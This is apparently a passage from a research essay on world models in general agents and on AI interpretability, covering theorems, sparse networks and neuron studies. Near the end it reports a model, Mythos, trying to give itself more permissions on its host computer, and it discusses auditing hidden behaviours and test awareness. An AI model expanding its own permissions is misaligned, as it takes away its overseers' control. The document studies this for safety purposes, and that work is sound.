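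About n bits are also enough. Legg describes a predictor that runs every program of up to n bits in parallel and copies one whose output matches the sequence so far. It also stores how many of these programs keep printing forever, which determines when it can stop waiting for the others. For n = 1,000, the predictor is a paragraph of instructions that anyone could follow, plus one number with about 300 digits. No general method can calculate this number, so there is no general way to find the predictor, even though it exists. If there were such a method, the predictor could use it instead of storing the number, and would then be shorter than the theorem allows.

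### What the theorem leaves open

A program of n bits may fill only a few pages, since a page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, holds 24,000 bits. The theorem therefore allows a five-page program that can learn every sequence that a program of slightly less than five pages can print. It also puts no limit on running time, and the predictor for n = 1,000 may have to run more than 10³⁰⁰ programs.

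Some simple predictors learn very complex sequences. If a million random bits are followed by zeros forever, a predictor that always guesses 0 makes no mistakes after the first million bits. If the same million bits repeat forever, the sequence has a complexity of about a million bits, but a short program can learn to predict it by detecting the repetition and copying the earlier bits from its record of what it has seen.

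The lower limit also applies only to predictors that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity. Legg shows that any single sequence can be learned by a predictor at most slightly more complex than the sequence itself. The complexity of a particular world therefore sets a maximum on how complex its predictor has to be, but no minimum. Legg also proves that some individual sequences of complexity n need predictors of about n bits. A complex world could be like one of those, or it could be like the repeating million bits and need only a simple predictor.

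A short predictor could still be hard to understand. Legg shows that Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what anyone can prove about powerful predictors once they exceed a moderate level of complexity. A person might read all of such a program and still be unable to prove how much it can predict.

### The ant on the beach

In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Herbert Simon described an ant walking home across a beach. Its path is irregular and hard to describe because the ant turns aside for every pebble and ridge. The ant may be following a simple rule, with the complexity of the path coming from the beach. Simon suggested that much of human behaviour is similar, but he counted the contents of a person's memory as part of the environment. This distinction matters for the million repeating bits, because the program is simple only if its record of the sequence doesn't count as part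 of it.

In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a robot can keep sensing its surroundings instead of consulting a stored description of them. Many of the short controllers in earlier sections fit this view. The MountainCar policy, for example, has nine numbers and never predicts where the car will be. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) write that the success of "model-free" agents, which learn to act without building an explicit model, has largely supported Brooks, but that there is growing evidence that such agents learn models implicitly.

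A robot can use the world as its model only for things it can sense before it has to act. If it must choose between two corridors without seeing the end of either, and cannot turn back, looking again does not help.

### What a good regulator has to contain

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is a famous attempt to prove that control requires a model. A regulator responds to events in a system, and the event and response together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, a measure of spread that is zero if the outcome is always the same. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator gives one fixed response to each event in the system.

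The proof is short. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes gives different responses to the same event, and these lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability from one response to the other would concentrate the outcomes and lower their entropy, so the regulator could not have been optimal. All its responses to an event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can keep one and drop the rest.

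Conant and Ashby call the resulting function from events to responses a model of the system. This is a weak sense of "model", because the function can give the same response to everything. A paperweight holds papers down in any wind, so by this definition it is a model of the wind. Richens and colleagues also object that constant functions count as models. The theorem also doesn't cover every good regulator, despite its title. If a house has two identical heaters and needs one of them in cold weather, a regulator that tosses a coin to pick a heater keeps the temperature as steady as one that always picks the same heater, but its response is not a function of the temperature. Conant and Ashby acknowledge such regulators and call them "unnecessarily complex".

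*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version for deterministic systems that does cover every good regulator. If an agent can keep itself and its environment within a set of acceptable states, an observer can treat each of the agent's internal states as a belief about the environment, and the beliefs change consistently as the agent receives new inputs. But the beliefs are the observer's interpretation, and they can be trivial. An agent with one internal state has one belief, which never changes. Neither theorem therefore puts a lower limit on an agent's complexity.

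### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues' result is much stronger because it concerns agents that can pursue many goals. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the term "world model" has no settled meaning. Richens and colleagues use it for any bounded-error approximation of the probabilities T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′.

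The environment is an MDP without rewards. It has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and the agent sees the whole state. The agent is goal-conditioned, meaning its policy receives a goal as well as the history. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "get to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or several sequences joined by "or". Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth at most n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

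Suppose a robot can press a button that turns on a green light with probability P. It receives this goal: "Either raise your left arm, then press the button 25 times and get at most k green lights, or raise your right arm, then press it 25 times and get more than k." The arm has no effect on the light, so the robot should raise the arm that goes with the likelier result. If P is 0.5, the chances are:

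| k | At most k green lights | More than k green lights | Best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 79% | Right |
| 11 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 12 | 50% | 50% | Either |
| 13 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 14 | 79% | 21% | Left |

A questioner who knows nothing about the button can now estimate P without seeing anyone press it. The questioner gives the robot this goal with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and notes the first k at which the robot raises its left arm. Here that is 12 or 13, and dividing by 25 gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52.

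Richens and colleagues prove that this works for every transition in the environment. The error of the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Each press adds two steps to the goal (getting into position to press, and the result), and raising an arm adds one, so 25 presses give a depth of n = 51. With P = 0.5 and no failures, the bound is √(0.5/50) = 0.1. The bound is larger than the example's actual error of 0.02 because it must also cover less favourable cases.

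The bound shrinks slowly as the goals get longer, and halving it to 0.05 takes a depth of 201. It also grows slowly with the failure rate. An agent that achieves only half the best possible chance of success still has a bound of 0.14 at depth 51. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.006, six times the probability, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the bound.

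Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. With goals of depth 50, the estimates had an average error of 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those that had learned from 10,000. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, yet the estimates were accurate on average. However, these agents chose their actions by planning with an explicit learned model, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model known to be there, but not that agents trained without an explicit model have one.

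### Agents with only immediate goals

An agent doesn't need a model of its environment if all its goals concern the very next state. Suppose a robot has two buttons and should get a green light on its next press. It only has to know which button is more likely to work. If both are equally likely to work, its choice is the same whether they work 1% or 99% of the time, so nobody can learn the probability from its behaviour. Richens and colleagues prove that knowing even the perfect policy for such goals doesn't narrow the range of possible values for any transition probability.

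An agent without a model in this sense can still have a long policy, because the policy must give the best action for every combination of a current state and a set of acceptable next states. With 20 states, a table of these combinations would have about 21 million rows. A short list of transition probabilities would be easier to read, and a reader could work out the best action by adding up a few of them.

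### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues' theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. The failure rate must now be below 1/2, because an agent that tosses a coin at every either-or goal gets at least half the best possible chance of success and reveals nothing. The guarantee is also weaker. For the button with P = 0.5, 25 presses and no failures, the error bound rises from 0.1 to about 0.18.

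The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals have no time limit, so the agent can wander at random until it has tried the right action in the right state often enough. Only its first action, which commits it to "at most k" or "more than k", requires knowledge. The goals also refer to the true states of the environment, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it has done so. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent that always observes the same thing could be optimal without knowing anything about the environment. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

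Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random. An example is "raise your left arm, then get a green light on the next press, or raise your right arm, then get no green light on the next two presses". If P is the chance of a green light on each press, the left arm is better when P is greater than (1 − P)², which means above about 0.38. Varying the lengths of the two runs gives tighter upper and lower bounds on P.

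In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) deals with hidden states by asking the agent to bet on future observations. Each bet specifies some actions and a possible result, which the agent bets for or against. Nayebi also replaces the worst-case failure rate with an average over many bets, which is closer to how people test real systems.

Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but a certain result has a 90% chance after one and 10% after the other. An agent whose memory is the same after both must bet the same way, or mix its bets in the same proportions. It wins half the time on average, while an agent that could tell the histories apart would win 90% of the time. The first agent therefore falls short by 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 44%. If an agent's average shortfall is small, its memory must distinguish most such pairs. Yamin and colleagues use similar reasoning in their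 theorem on agents that could be in either of two environments.

An agent can make the best choice in these bets without knowing the exact probabilities, because the best bet is the same whether a result has a 60% or a 90% chance. Nayebi proves that even perfect betting does not generally reveal the probabilities. To recover them, the tester has to offer a choice between betting on the result and a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. With ten different lotteries and an agent that makes no mistakes, the typical error in the estimated probabilities is at most 0.05.

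### Only what the goals test

The only distinctions these theorems require an agent to make are those that affect its success at the goals in question. If no goal depends on the colour of the button, the agent can be completely wrong about its colour. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) likewise derives only a partial model from an agent's ability to achieve a particular set of goals.

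Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that no realistic agent does well at everything. They prove that for any imperfect memoryless agent and any failure rate below 100%, there is some goal on which the agent does worse than that rate allows. Small faults can compound over long goals. An agent that is 1% less likely than the best agent to get through a certain step has 0.7% of the best agent's chance of getting through it 500 times in a row.

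Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. An agent that buys things on websites may know what happens when it logs in or submits an order, but have false expectations about pages it never needs. If the agent makes no mistakes on goals about a given transition, their method recovers that transition's probability to within about 0.02 after 25 attempts, whatever the agent believes about the rest of the environment. But the tester has to know the true probability to certify that the agent has it right, so the method cannot certify an agent's knowledge of an environment the tester doesn't know.

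### How much information is that?

Richens and colleagues' result implies a minimum length for a general agent. The procedure that queries the agent is a short program, and together the two output the environment's approximate transition probabilities. The agent therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of those probabilities, to the accuracy that its goals require.

That description can be very short. In the ten-coin environment from an earlier section, an agent that can handle long goals about every coin must in effect know more than ten million transition probabilities. All of them follow from the sentence "action i tosses coin i". A program made of this sentence and a planner that calculates the best action for any goal would be a general agent for this environment. A person could read the program in a few minutes, although its calculations could take a very long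 time.

An agent needs more information in an environment with many unrelated facts. If its goals depend on whether each of the 300 foods in the previous section is safe or poisonous, it needs close to 300 bits of information about them, which fits in fewer than 40 characters of text. The real world contains far more unrelated facts, such as street names and the side effects of medicines, but nobody has measured how many an agent with a given range of goals would need.

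The agent also doesn't always have to store these facts in advance. It has to for the either-or goals because they require it to commit with its first action, before it can find anything out. If the robot could press the button a few hundred times before raising an arm, a short rule for counting green lights would usually be enough. The robot would still need the information in its memory by the time it chose, but its program wouldn't have to contain it. Brooks's view therefore holds only for agents that have time to look or experiment before they commit.

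The theorems also do not determine where the information is. "Contains a world model" means only that someone could work out the probabilities by asking the agent enough questions. A giant table that lists the best action for every goal would contain a world model in this sense, even if no part of the table looked like one. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem does not show whether an agent uses its model to plan.

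Nayebi's result on "informational modularity" has a similar limit. If an agent must answer some questions about cooking and others about driving, its memory must keep the distinctions that matter for each subject, but this does not imply that it has separate parts for the two. As with the hotel robot's ten facts, named bits and unnamed combinations can preserve the same distinctions, but only the named bits are easy to read. Nayebi also proves that two successful agents that remember nothing unnecessary must have equivalent memories. But memories count as equivalent if a fixed code translates one into the other, so one could be readable and the other not.

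In a small environment, the questions could make part of an opaque agent readable. In Richens and colleagues' experiment, which has 20 states and five actions, they produce a table of 2,000 probabilities, most of them zero. Richens and colleagues also show that if an agent acts almost optimally according to its own beliefs, the same questions reveal those beliefs, even where they are wrong. A person could then compare the table with the real environment to find the agent's mistakes. However, the questioner has to supply the list of states, and asking a separate series of questions about each transition is impractical for a game like Tetris, which has more than 10⁶⁰ states.

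## Can a general agent be transparent without being compact?

A general agent could be transparent without being compact if every question about its behaviour had an answer in some small part that a person could find and read. An encyclopedia is similar, since anyone can look up an entry and check it even though the whole is far too long to memorise. No agent with the range of today's large AI models is this transparent. Researchers are working towards it by building agents from readable parts, having opaque models write a readable program for each task, and learning to read the opaque models themselves.

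### A world model, a planner and a goal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes separating what an agent knows from what it should achieve and from how it chooses actions. The paper describes three components. A world model states mathematically how the agent's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or at least a quantified guarantee, that the agent meets the specification if the world model is correct.

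Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a related proposal in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). Neural networks would learn a task, and automated tools would then convert what they had learned into code whose properties a computer can prove. People would not need to understand the AI that finds a proof, because a short program can check the proof.

The planner may therefore stay opaque. Suppose an agent sets the doses for a hospital infusion pump. The staff would have to read the model of how the drug builds up in the body, the rule that its concentration must stay below a limit, and the proof checker. They might still be unable to predict the next dose, but they would know that no plan can exceed the limit if the model is right.

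The main objection is that the world model may be too large for people to check. The theorems in the previous section show that any general agent needs information about its environment, but here people also have to verify that information. The drug model might fit on a page, but a model for a household robot would have to cover stairs, pets, medicines and much else. If it left out that small children put things in their mouths, a valid proof that the robot never endangers anyone might not hold in a real home.

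Ahmed and colleagues add that correct world models can be complicated, and that small errors in them compound when a planner simulates many steps. One of their baselines, WorldCoder, has a language model write a Python model of a game and then plans with it. WorldCoder scored −19 in Pong, while their own short program, which uses no world model, scored +18. WorldCoder was limited to 30 calls to the language model, so more calls might have produced a better model. But even a correct model may not be enough, since their controllers scored higher than a planner with the true simulator on six of ten simulated robot tasks.

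Plans can also be too long to follow, as in chess, and a short goal can have consequences its readers did not foresee. Suppose the traffic lights at a junction minimise the total time cars spend waiting over the next half hour. Letting one car out of a side road would delay 300 cars on the main road by ten seconds each, or 3,000 seconds. Keeping the car waiting for the full half hour adds only 1,800 seconds, so the lights never let it out.

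Supporters of this design would have to write a model of an open-ended environment, such as a home, in parts that people can check one by one. The model would also have to stay accurate when the agent does things that nobody has tried.

### A readable program for each task

An opaque model can also write a short controller for a task that then runs without it, as with the programs for Pong and Flappy Bird. Ahmed and colleagues recommend this for tasks where simple reactions work well and a full world model would take a lot of work to build. Their finished Atari programs choose an action in about 11 microseconds, compared with 1.29 seconds for a language model that picks every move.

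The program that acts is then transparent if it is short and the reader understands its inputs. A person can read it before it runs, and the model that wrote it can affect later actions only by replacing it. AMP1, the robot system from the section on contact, lacks this advantage because its model writes new code after seeing each result.

Even when a program is readable, the model's choice of that program remains opaque. Suppose a model writes a purchasing program for a shop, and the program always picks the same supplier when two prices are equal. A reader can see the rule but cannot tell from the code whether the model chose that supplier for a reason or at random. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through code, similarly notes that perception, human intentions and a model's internal reasoning are not code, although code can record or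 check parts of them.

A more serious problem is that the agent's generality remains in the opaque model. When gravity reversed in Flappy Bird, changing the old program's constants was not enough, so the game needed a new program. A person can review every new program if conditions change once a month, but not if they change every minute. At that pace, the opaque model is in effect choosing the actions. Many short programs can also interact in ways that are hard to foresee, as the rules of the NetHack programs did.

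Some tasks may have no suitable program. For example, a program that has to recognise pain in a face would still depend on an opaque neural network. Supporters would have to measure how much useful work short programs can do, and how often reviewers catch a program that does something unwanted.

### Does variety make a network easier to read?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a trained network computes its outputs. The network's basic pieces are neurons, which each output one number, and weights, which set the strength of the connections between neurons. If these pieces have simple meanings, a person could read the ones that matter for a question, even in a network with billions of weights.

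Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, proposed that variety in the environment helps produce such meanings. They trained a network to play CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the player must avoid sawblades and enemies to reach a coin. They found features in the network (patterns of activity across neurons) that responded to coins, enemies, sawblades and the edges of platforms.

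Hilton and colleagues' "diversity hypothesis" says that a network usually develops readable features at a given level of abstraction, such as individual objects, if and only if its training environments vary enough at that level. A network that sees the same few game levels repeatedly can memorise them, for example by using a background detail as a cue to jump. If every game level is new, the network has to recognise the obstacles themselves. Hilton and colleagues do not expect variety always to be enough, because a feature must also be useful for the task.

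The location of the readable features fits this explanation. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but has only a few visual patterns and a few simple rules. The readable features appeared mainly in the third of the network's five image-processing layers, which locates objects. Earlier layers seemed to store memorised colour patterns, and later ones mixed combinations of objects in ways that were hard to decipher.

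To test the hypothesis, the researchers varied the number of training levels. They trained two networks for each number, and two of the researchers rated eight features in each network. The table shows averages:

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
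| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

A network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how much time was left in each one. It resembles the Atari-playing agents that Danesh and colleagues could replace with fixed sequences of actions.

The ratings are rough. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features readable, while the other judged only 8.75% readable. The raters could also partly guess how many levels a network had seen, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call their hypothesis "highly unproven".

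The researchers had stronger evidence that the features meant what they seemed to mean. When they edited the weights to blind the network to sawblades, failures caused by sawblades rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, while other failures barely changed. But the edit only partly blinded the network, since sawblades caused the unedited network to fail in 32.2% of levels when they were made invisible. The network therefore had other ways of detecting sawblades that the researchers had not found.

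Later evidence bears on the hypothesis only indirectly. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, describes retraining an older image-recognition network, InceptionV1, with newer design features. The share of easily readable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%, although the training images and the network's size stayed the same. Variety in the training data is therefore not the only thing that matters. This does not refute the hypothesis, since the images may already have been varied enough.

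A varied environment can also make a controller harder to read as a whole. When Danesh and colleagues studied Atari games with randomness, the state machines they extracted were no longer easy to analyse. Variety may give each part of a network a clearer meaning but also require more parts.

### Networks with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make networks readable through training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do the task. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

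One circuit closes a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it:

1. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind.
2. A second neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
3. A later component uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where the model produces the matching mark.

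The circuit uses nine connections. Its main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so they are not completely separate from everything else the model does.

Another circuit determines whether the model ends a Python list with one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. To simplify, two opening brackets among ten symbols average 0.2, but two among 100 average only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A transparent controller should let people predict mistakes on new inputs in this way.

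Gao and colleagues chose three simple-looking circuits to study closely, and each still took a researcher about a day. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. The team concludes that its method cannot produce frontier models or fully explain existing ones, and considers it possible that capable models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

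In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) deleted one weight at a time, recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short Python rule to identify those places. For one weight in OpenAI's model, the rule picks out the words "import" and "from". A rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%.

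About 15% of the nonzero weights in one sparse model and about 10% in another reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. These figures may be too low, because the rules could express little more than tests on a few neighbouring words. But even when a weight passes, its rule describes only when the weight matters, and a reader would still have to work out what the weight does there.

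### Are ordinary networks already readable?

Many researchers had given up on interpreting individual neurons because the same neuron can respond to inputs that seem unrelated. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. Cammarata argues that most of these concepts are related. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

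Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. In the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these outputs have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These estimates are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job.

In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Using only a description, a second model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. However, the comparison passages were random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a similar subject.

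*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

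Even if each neuron is readable, the number of neurons remains a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active per token (a word or part of a word) to limit the rise in its prediction error to 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one second per neuron, a person would need more than three days to read a single token's neurons in the largest model. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% estimate but has not yet done so.

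An accurate description of each part also may not be enough to predict what the whole will do, as with HalfCheetah's 102 weights. To show that networks are readable, researchers would have to use such descriptions to predict how a large model behaves in new situations, as Gao and colleagues did for a small model's handling of brackets.

### The case against full explanations

In 2019, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that advanced AI will make some decisions that nobody can explain both accurately and understandably. Suppose a bank's system weighs 200 facts about each applicant. "Your income was too low" is easy to understand but leaves out the other 199 facts, while the full calculation is hard to follow. Yampolskiy also argued that people would be unable to fully understand some complete explanations.

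This argument is strongest against complete explanations. A narrower question, such as whether a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned £5,000 more, can have an exact answer that is easy to understand. Even to rule out a complete explanation, a sceptic would have to show that a particular ability has no short, accurate description in any vocabulary people could learn. The proofs in earlier sections establish something similar only for specially constructed tasks, and often for only one representation language at a time.

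In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. A large model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte. They argue that compressing a model this much loses the unusual cases, which often matter most for safety. They add that if a paragraph could replace the model, nobody would have needed such a large one.

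A long explanation that people consult one piece at a time, like an encyclopedia, avoids part of this objection because nobody has to hold it all in mind. But a reader who does not expect an unusual case will not know which entry to look up. Defenders of mechanistic interpretability would have to show that their methods find such cases before those cases cause harm.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to interpretability's poor record. For example, DeepMind's sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activity as a short list of active features, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. The article predates the sparse models and neuron studies described above, but that work has not yet shown that anyone can explain a frontier model as a whole. To understand AI, Hendrycks and Hiscott instead favour studying patterns across many neurons and using those patterns to change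 a model's behaviour.

### Questions that need only part of the answer

Two leading research teams have moved away from the goal of full understanding. Google DeepMind's team announced the change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic towards monitoring models and investigating incidents. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so their text reveals less.

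Safety questions differ in how much of an agent a person has to understand:

| Question | What a person needs to understand |
|---|---|
| Does the model recognise that this is a test? | One internal signal |
| Why did it delete those files? | The parts that influenced that action |
| Did further training add a hidden behaviour? | The parts that changed |
| Can the pump exceed the dose limit? | The world model, the limit and the proof checker |
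| What will the agent do in any new situation? | Potentially everything |

Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that comparing a model's neurons before and after further training helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also found that most methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge seemed to hide that knowledge rather than remove it. Neurons were less useful for detecting harmful text, where classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better.

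Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse, readable counterpart of a large model for one narrow area, such as deception. This would take much less work than explaining the whole model, but the area would have to include the right cases. A counterpart trained on lies told to users might not cover an agent that hides a mistake in its code.

Being able to read a signal also does not let engineers predict what will happen if they change it. *The Story So Far*, an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an investigation of Anthropic's model Mythos, which had tried to give itself more permissions on the computer it was running on. Researchers found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active at the time. When they blocked these features, the model became more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognise actions it should avoid.

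Reading part of a model can prove that a problem exists more easily than it can prove that none does. Finding one hidden behaviour is enough to show that the model has some, but an auditor who finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place. The researchers who blinded the CoinRun network to sawblades would have made that mistake if they had stopped at the first feature they found.
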